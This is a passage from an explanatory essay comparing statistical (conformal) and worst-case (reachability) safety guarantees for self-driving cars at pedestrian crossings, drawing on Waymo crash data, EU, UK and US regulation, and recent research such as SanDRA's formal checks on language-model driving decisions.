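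Crashes with serious injuries are the nearest substitute for deaths. Waymo counts about three in which anyone was seriously injured or killed, inside or outside the car, compared with 58 for the benchmark. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths. But a fleet could avoid most ordinary crashes and still have an unusual kind of crash that is often fatal, and three events are too few to rule this out.

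Future driving may also differ from the driving behind these figures. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see it as a limitation that the cars use only urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. None of Waymo's cities in these figures gets much snow, and the comparison excludes freeways. Results also vary by city. The IIHS researchers found 76 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and, from a small sample, 4 per cent more in Austin.

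When a company enters a new city, it has at first driven too few miles there to compare its casualty rate with a benchmark. In release notes from September 2025, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its benchmark analysis for this reason. Nine months later, it had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta and included the city. By the rule of three, even 8.6 million miles without a pedestrian injury would not quite be enough to show that the rate was below the average benchmark for Waymo's cities.

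The same difficulty affects new software. Waymo's figures combine every version that has driven without a human, and the company acknowledges that splitting them up would weaken the statistics. The two latest editions of its data allow a rough check. Between the end of March and the end of June 2026, the fleet added 50.7 million miles, the number of pedestrian injury crashes rose from six to seven, and the number expected of human drivers rose from 81 to 93. One crash instead of about 12 implies, with 95 per cent confidence, a reduction of at least 60 per cent in those three months. Later corrections to the reports could change such small counts, and the period may include several releases.

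At this pace, the whole fleet drives 8.7 million miles in about 16 days. A release that doubled the human rate of pedestrian injuries would probably be noticed within weeks, though only after people had been hurt. The 1.3 billion miles for deaths would take more than six years, and the software would have changed many times by then. A release with a fault that appears only in rare situations, such as outside a school at drop-off time, might hardly affect the total.

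### What regulators ask for

The EU regulation defines risk as unreasonable if the overall level for passengers and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, objected to the draft. It wanted the criterion to require more safety than current traffic achieves, and to cover serious injuries as well as deaths.

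The regulation also has specific rules for pedestrians. In a town, the car must avoid hitting anyone who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, if the car is travelling at no more than 60 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h.

These limits exclude some of the people in the example crossing. Someone crossing at 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h) is already above the limit, as is a child running at 3 m/s (10.8 km/h). For faster pedestrians, the car may switch from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity if avoidance is no longer possible and the manufacturer can show that the switch increases safety.

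Another rule covers people who start to cross in front of the car. At 30 km/h, the car must avoid a collision if it is at least 0.94 s away when the person enters its lane and the person was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand. The 0.94 s corresponds to 7.9 m, and the example car needs only 6.8 m to stop. It could therefore pass the pedestrian at the kerb at 30 km/h and still satisfy this rule, although the worst-case calculation for a pedestrian moving at 2 m/s limited it to 13 km/h.

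The EU has introduced such vehicles cautiously. *EU 2022/1426 & interpretation document and transition to large series* (2024), a presentation by DG GROW, the European Commission's industry department, lists a limit of 1,500 vehicles per series and describes the planned move to larger numbers. The Commission amended the regulation in 2026, including the rules on which parking systems it covers.

UN Regulation 157 covers lane keeping on motorways with a driver present, so it has little to do with pedestrians in towns. The UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules has drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and monitoring of the cars in use.

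Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", which is a higher standard than the average driver. This standard would answer Streetsblog's objection, but it is harder to test with crash data, because nobody knows how many miles careful and competent drivers cover or how often they hit pedestrians. A company would have to compare its software with a model of such a driver in simulated situations, as Waymo did for the Santa Monica collision.

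The United States does not require federal approval of driving software before it goes on the road. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal equipment standards, and NHTSA can investigate and order recalls afterwards. Since 2021, companies have also had to report crashes to NHTSA. California requires permits for testing and deployment, and since 2014 companies that test there have had to report every crash that causes an injury or any property damage. But the IIHS points out that the crash-reporting rules don't require companies to report their mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily and other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates.

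### A probabilistic proof in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Waymo uses one to decide whether a software version is ready. The company describes its crash statistics as a check after deployment and says they don't establish whether the cars are safe enough.

A conformal guarantee could support one step in such an argument, such as the claim that, on the approved streets, the forecast error stays within the planner's margin in at least 95 per cent of crossings. The theorem and the 999 recordings would be the evidence for this claim. Each assumption would also need its own evidence, for instance that the new streets resemble the recorded ones, that the detector finds the pedestrians, and that the planner always has an admissible plan.

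The EU regulation already provides for claims of this kind. A manufacturer that departs from the prescribed test scenario parameters must document its own safety metrics and the assumptions behind them, and support both with data from cars in service.

A 5 per cent miss rate is much easier to monitor than a death rate, because a fleet can collect 1,000 crossings quickly and nobody has to be hurt for the company to learn that its margins are too small. With only 100 crossings, the company can easily fail to detect a doubled miss rate. With 1,000 independent crossings and an alarm at 64 or more misses, it would fail to detect a rise from 5 to 8 per cent only about 2 per cent of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 3 per cent. However, the check works only for people the software has detected.

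The proof could also raise the engineers' confidence before the first driverless mile, and that confidence affects how much the later miles can establish, as the mailing-list post explains. But a 5 per cent bound per crossing implies very little about deaths by itself, so most of the confidence would have to come from the other steps.

Such an argument can most easily go wrong when it combines the steps. Suppose forecasts fail in one crossing in 20, emergency braking would be too late in one in 1,000, and a collision requires both. If the two are independent, a collision occurs in one crossing in 20,000. But a child who runs out suddenly is both hard to forecast and hard to brake for. If braking is too late only in crossings where the forecast has also failed, the collision rate is one in 1,000, twenty times as high, even though both original figures are correct.

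## The two kinds of guarantee compared and combined

At the example crossing, a conformal planner and a worst-case planner would treat the same pedestrian differently. The table uses a conformal radius of 0.9 m at every step, which, like the other numbers, is illustrative. In the worst-case model, the pedestrian can immediately move at 2 m/s.

| | Conformal planner | Worst-case planner |
|---|---|---|
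| Event excluded | Car comes within 0.5 m of the pedestrian at a planning step | Collision while the car is moving |
| Strength | Fails in at most 5% of crossings, on average | Holds in every crossing the model allows |
| Assumption about motion | New crossing is exchangeable with the recorded ones | Pedestrian never exceeds 2 m/s |
| Data needed | 999 recorded crossings | None for the proof, but evidence for the speed limit |
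| If the assumption is wrong | Failure rate may exceed 5% across the fleet | No guarantee for the crossings outside the model |
| Result | Car stays 1.4 m from the forecast position and passes at 30 km/h | Car passes at no more than 13 km/h |

The strengths of the two guarantees are hard to compare because they refer to different events. A car can breach the distance rule without harming anyone, and a collision in which a pedestrian walks into a stopped car does not violate passive safety.

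Suppose the pedestrian is looking at her phone and is predicted to stay where she is. The conformal planner passes at 30 km/h, because she is 1.5 m from the path and the required clearance is only 1.4 m. The worst-case planner slows to 13 km/h, which adds about 1.6 s for every 10 m driven at that speed. In nearly all such crossings she stays put and slowing down has no benefit. If she steps out at 2 m/s at the worst moment, the slower car has stopped by the time she reaches its path, while the faster one is still moving at 17 km/h.

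Traffic rules can reverse this order. A verifier that assumes pedestrians stay on the pavement lets the car pass at 30 km/h. If 8 per cent of people on this street step out anyway, at 1.5 m/s, while the predictor forecasts that they will wait, about 80 of the 999 recordings will show one-second errors of about 1.5 m. Only 49 errors rank above the 950th, so the conformal radius grows to about 1.5 m and the car has to stay 2 m from the forecast position. The conformal planner may then no longer pass the pedestrian 1.5 m away, but the verifier still permits 30 km/h until she visibly breaks the rule. If only 4 per cent of people stepped out, the conformal radius could exclude all of their errors, and both planners would pass at 30 km/h.

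### The premises of each proof

The worst-case proof has two premises: every pedestrian at the crossing moves within the allowed set, and no movement in that set leads to a collision with a moving car. Software can check the second premise. The first covers everyone who will ever stand at that kerb, so one person running at 3 m/s makes it false.

The conformal proof assumes exchangeable errors, which is a claim about frequencies. One runner doesn't contradict that assumption, because the proof allows for 50 misses in 1,000 crossings. With a single calibrated radius, about that many do occur. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues also give an upper limit on coverage, 95.1 per cent for 999 recordings if the errors vary continuously.

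In the earlier school example, the miss rate nearly doubled when the share of runners rose from 4 to 9 per cent, even though the recordings already contained every behaviour involved. The worst-case proof still holds after this change, as long as the runners stay below the maximum speed assumed in the proof.

A runner who exceeds the limit refutes the premise, but the proof still works for everyone else. If a share ε of crossings falls outside the model, and the car itself behaves as modelled, then

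P( collision while the car is moving ) ≤ ε

Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 moves faster than 2 m/s. Then "always" is false, but the failure rate is at most 0.1 per cent, a fiftieth of what the conformal proof permits. If engineers record 2,995 independent crossings and nobody exceeds 2 m/s, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that ε is at most 0.1 per cent. But this claim assumes that new crossings resemble the recorded ones, so it can fail near a school for the same reason a conformal radius can.

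The consequences of a false premise also depend on the car's speed. When a child running at 3 m/s enters the path, the car that was passing at 13 km/h is travelling at most 7 km/h, while the car that was passing at 30 km/h may still be travelling at 24 km/h. Some of the worst-case planner's advantage comes from driving slowly, and that part would remain even if the proof were wrong.

### "Assumption-free" and "certain"

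Conformal prediction requires no assumptions about the network or the shape of the error distribution, but it does assume exchangeability. In that limited sense, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues are correct when they write in their survey that it "requires no assumptions on learned models and underlying data distributions". Lindemann and Deshmukh use the label "no assumptions needed" in tutorial slides, but in the same slides they assume that the calibration data are independent and come from one distribution. A planner also needs an admissible plan at every step and pedestrians who don't react to the car.

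The survey describes verification as an exhaustive check of all possible behaviours of a system, and statistical verification as a check of a share 1 − δ of them. "All possible" means all the behaviours in the model, so verification makes it certain that the conclusion follows from the model, but not that the model matches what happens on the street. The worst-case passing speed at the same kerb could therefore range from 6 to 56 km/h, depending on how the pedestrian is assumed to move.

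### The case for probabilistic proof

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, argue that developers of AI-controlled machines should prove that the residual risk is below a threshold θ, and then keep lowering θ, instead of seeking a proof that covers every scenario. The residual risk is the average of f(x) over the scenarios x that the machine meets, where f(x) is 1 if the scenario ends in a failure and 0 otherwise. A probabilistic proof allows some failures, whereas a deterministic proof requires f(x) = 0 for every x.

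They have two objections to deterministic proof. The number of scenarios grows exponentially with the number of variables, so checking every scenario takes too long for complex machines on open streets. Engineers can simplify the model, but they must then broaden it to cover every rare case, so it treats many safe situations as dangerous. In the example crossing, a model that includes a running child makes the car pass every adult at 6 km/h.

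They add that society already accepts small risks, and cite a threshold of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for aircraft. To their knowledge, nobody has yet established that a self-driving car will never crash in real traffic.

Ordinary simulation tests don't satisfy them either, because a simulator can differ from the road and make the risk look too small. They therefore propose a bound with four terms:

observed failure rate + sampling error + error in the simulated car + error in the simulated surroundings < θ

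The last term is the hardest to control. If the simulated and real distributions of scenarios have a total variation distance of 1 in 10,000, the error can be just as large, which is 100 times a threshold of one failure in a million scenarios. He and colleagues acknowledge that the gap is difficult to quantify. Their approach avoids an explicit limit on how people can move, but it needs a limit on how much the simulated streets differ from real ones. Engineers can hardly check that difference to one part in a million.

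The argument also gives only limited support to the conformal planners built so far, because they permit failures in 5 or 10 per cent of episodes, while the thresholds He and colleagues have in mind are many orders of magnitude smaller.

### The reply from formal methods

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set may cover most of the places where a system ends up but miss a rare group of outcomes that lies apart from the rest. The missed outcomes can be the dangerous ones. The paper compares such sets with the full reachable set by their Hausdorff distance, the largest distance from any point in one set to the nearest point in the other.

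If the predictor expects the pedestrian in the example to stand still, the conformal region after one second is a disc with a radius of 0.9 m, and the reachable set is a disc with a radius of 2 m. The Hausdorff distance between them is 1.1 m. The ring between the two circles includes positions in front of the car, which a safety proof most needs to cover. This seems the strongest reply to He and colleagues, because the average risk can be low even if every failure involves the same rare kind of pedestrian.

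The objection about computing time applies to proofs about a complete AI system on every street, whereas online verification checks only the next manoeuvre and doesn't analyse the network that proposed it. In *SanDRA*, where a language model makes the driving decisions, the safety check took 0.033 s on average.

The criticism that formal methods are too conservative is harder to answer, at least for driving near pedestrians. A faster computer would not raise the 13 km/h limit, because that limit follows from the assumed pedestrian speed of 2 m/s, the 1.5 m gap and how hard the car can brake.

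He and colleagues propose using formal methods to prove safety for a set of scenarios Ω and statistical methods to bound the risk in all the others. At the crossing, Ω could contain every scenario in which the pedestrian stays below 2 m/s. A car that passes at 13 km/h is then safe throughout Ω, and the recordings provide an upper bound on ε, the share of pedestrians outside it. This combination gives a much lower failure probability than the conformal planner's 5 per cent, but the car still has to slow down for everyone.

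### Conformal bounds as inputs to reachability

Engineers can also limit statistics to the part of the system they can't model. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) do this for perception in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. They know how the vehicle moves but have no usable model of how a camera and neural network turn a scene into a position estimate.

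The combined method first uses conformal prediction to find a bound that the perception error stays below throughout a run with probability 1 − α. It then calculates worst-case reachable sets, allowing every error up to that bound. The true state can leave these sets only if an error exceeds the bound, so it stays inside them for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α.

The method divides the possible states into regions because a single bound would be too wide where perception works well. The score for a region is the largest error that a run produces there. Each region gets its own bound and its own share of α, and the union bound combines them.

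They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill. A neural network estimated the car's position from blurred images. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps each, using 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate and 2,000 to test. The target was 95 per cent.

| Error bounds | Total width of the reachable sets | Test runs within the error bounds | Verification time |
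|---|---|---|---|
| Vary with time, best result | 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 hours |
| Two regions | 9.85 | 95.1% | 116 hours |
| Seven regions | 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 hours |

With seven regions, the reachable sets were 21 per cent smaller than with the time-varying bounds of Cleaveland and colleagues, but verification took five times as long. With only two regions, the sets were much larger. Geng and colleagues describe the blur as a distribution shift, but they also calibrated on blurred runs. The network had not trained on blurred images, so the test shows that calibration can make up for a poor network, but not that the bounds still hold if the distribution changes after calibration.

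Suppose the engineers at the example crossing find that the position error stays below 0.3 m in 95 per cent of crossings. The pedestrian may then be only 1.2 m from the path, so the worst-case passing speed drops from 13 to 9 km/h. The guarantee now holds in at least 95 per cent of crossings instead of always, but only the sensor errors have to be exchangeable. Pedestrians may run more often than before or react to the car, as long as they stay below 2 m/s.

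If the error bound fails, for instance in fog, the 95 per cent figure is no longer valid. The worst-case result still holds in every crossing where the error stays within 0.3 m, but the car cannot identify which crossings those are.

The 95 per cent is also an average over calibration sets. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) gives a two-level guarantee instead, which is more useful for a set that engineers calculate once and install in every car.

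### Checking a requirement while driving

A third combination takes the requirement from formal methods and the confidence from conformal prediction. The requirement is written in signal temporal logic, a language for requirements over time, such as "always stay at least 0.5 m from the pedestrian". The logic assigns each trajectory a robustness value, which is positive if the trajectory meets the requirement and measures the margin. In this example, the robustness is the smallest distance to the pedestrian during the crossing minus 0.5 m.

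*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) uses the score

R = (robustness of the predicted trajectory) − (robustness of the actual trajectory)

and calibrates a bound C on it. If the predicted robustness is greater than C, the actual trajectory meets the requirement with probability at least 1 − δ. Suppose the forecast has the car passing at 1.5 m, so the predicted robustness is 1.0 m. With C = 0.9 m, the software can confirm the requirement with 0.1 m to spare. The paper also allows for a limited distribution shift, which makes C larger. At C = 1.1 m, the software could no longer confirm that the car will keep its distance, although it might.

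This score has two advantages over the distance between the forecast and actual positions. It covers the whole crossing with one number, so it needs no union bound over the time steps. It also counts only errors that made the crossing look safer than it was, so a pedestrian who unexpectedly walks away from the road doesn't enlarge the margin.

If the shift exceeds the allowance, the software may confirm unsafe crossings at an unknown rate, with no worst-case guarantee to limit the damage. A car could use the check more safely if it also kept a verified fail-safe manoeuvre available, because it would still have a safe option after a wrong confirmation.

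### Switching to the worst case when forecasts look unreliable

Contreras, Shorinwa and Schwager (2024), in *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles*, try to combine the speed of one planner with the caution of the other. Ten small neural networks forecast the same pedestrian's motion. While the forecasts roughly agree, the planner uses their average. If their disagreement exceeds a threshold, it switches to the pedestrian's reachable set, which assumes only a maximum speed.

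Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that familiar behaviour triggers the switch in about 4 per cent of cases. This guarantee limits false alarms but not how often the software misses unfamiliar behaviour, which matters more for safety.

Five planners were compared in 20 simulations each. In some, the pedestrian followed a recorded path across the road. In the others, the pedestrian behaved normally for 1.3 s and then ran at the car to force a collision.

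| Planner | Ordinary pedestrian: car got past | Pedestrian who runs at the car |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast only | 70% | collisions |
| 2023 conformal planner by Lindemann and colleagues | 60% | collisions |
| Average forecast with switch to reachable sets | 60% | no collisions |
| Reachable sets only | never | no collisions |

The fifth planner, which calibrates reachable sets, was about as cautious as the last one in the table. The switching planner was as useful as the conformal one with ordinary pedestrians and avoided the collisions with the other pedestrians. But even 20 runs without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14 per cent.

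In a separate test, the software recognised the running pedestrian 91.3 per cent of the time and raised false alarms 4.4 per cent of the time. With a larger predictor and recorded pedestrians from nuScenes, it recognised 211 of 230 altered trajectories. It also raised an alarm on 13.9 per cent of ordinary ones, because a single alarm at any step marked the whole trajectory as unfamiliar.

Neither guarantee holds when the software fails to detect unfamiliar behaviour. The car then follows the average forecast, to which Contreras and colleagues add no safety margin. The ten networks can also all make the same wrong forecast. If a child stands still at the kerb, all ten may forecast that she will wait, so there is no disagreement between forecasts to give a warning before she runs.

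An alarm may also come too late. The reachable-set planner is described as guaranteed safe, but it needs a safe plan at the moment of the switch. If the example car is doing 30 km/h and is 6 m from the crossing point when the alarm comes, it can't stop in time. The later planner by Guo and colleagues has a similar gap, because it brakes without a certificate if no manoeuvre passes its check. The fail-safe method of Pek and Althoff avoids the problem by letting the car continue only after finding a safe manoeuvre.

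### A worst-case check on a learned decision

*SanDRA* follows that order. A language model proposes and ranks three driving actions, such as "decelerate and follow the lane". The software translates each action into a temporal-logic formula and checks whether the car can carry it out without entering any area that other road users could occupy. It uses the first action that passes. If none does, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre.

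The method was compared with DiLu, an earlier language-model driver without formal verification, on a simulated highway. Each setting had ten traffic situations, repeated three times. The table shows the share of runs without a collision and omits the versions that also enforced traffic rules.

| Method | Four lanes, lighter traffic | Four lanes, denser traffic | Five lanes, denser traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
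| DiLu | 93.3% | 53.3% | 76.7% |
| *SanDRA*, most likely forecasts | 83.3% | 73.3% | 83.3% |
| *SanDRA*, worst-case predictions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The version in the middle row used the same verification software but checked each action only against the most likely movement of other vehicles. It crashed even though it could fall back on emergency braking, because in some situations no safe action was left by the time it did so. The worst-case version reduced the average distance driven only slightly in lighter traffic, from 114.4 m to 113.6 m, and by 5 to 12 per cent in the denser settings.

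These tests involved highway vehicles, which can't move sideways as freely as a pedestrian at a kerb. But they do show how the worst-case guarantee still holds when the language model proposes a dangerous action or answers too late, because the proof doesn't depend on the model's answer. Late answers are a concern because GPT-4o took 5.56 s on average, and the example car travels 46 m in that time. The guarantee fails only if another road user breaks the assumed limits or rules, or if the model of the car or its sensors are wrong.

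A conformal predictor could replace the language model in this design, and a distribution shift would then delay the car instead of making it less safe. But the worst-case check would still limit the example car to 13 km/h beside the pedestrian, however good the forecasts were, though they could help it slow down early and smoothly. To pass at 30 km/h, the car would need a model that rules out a sudden step into the road.
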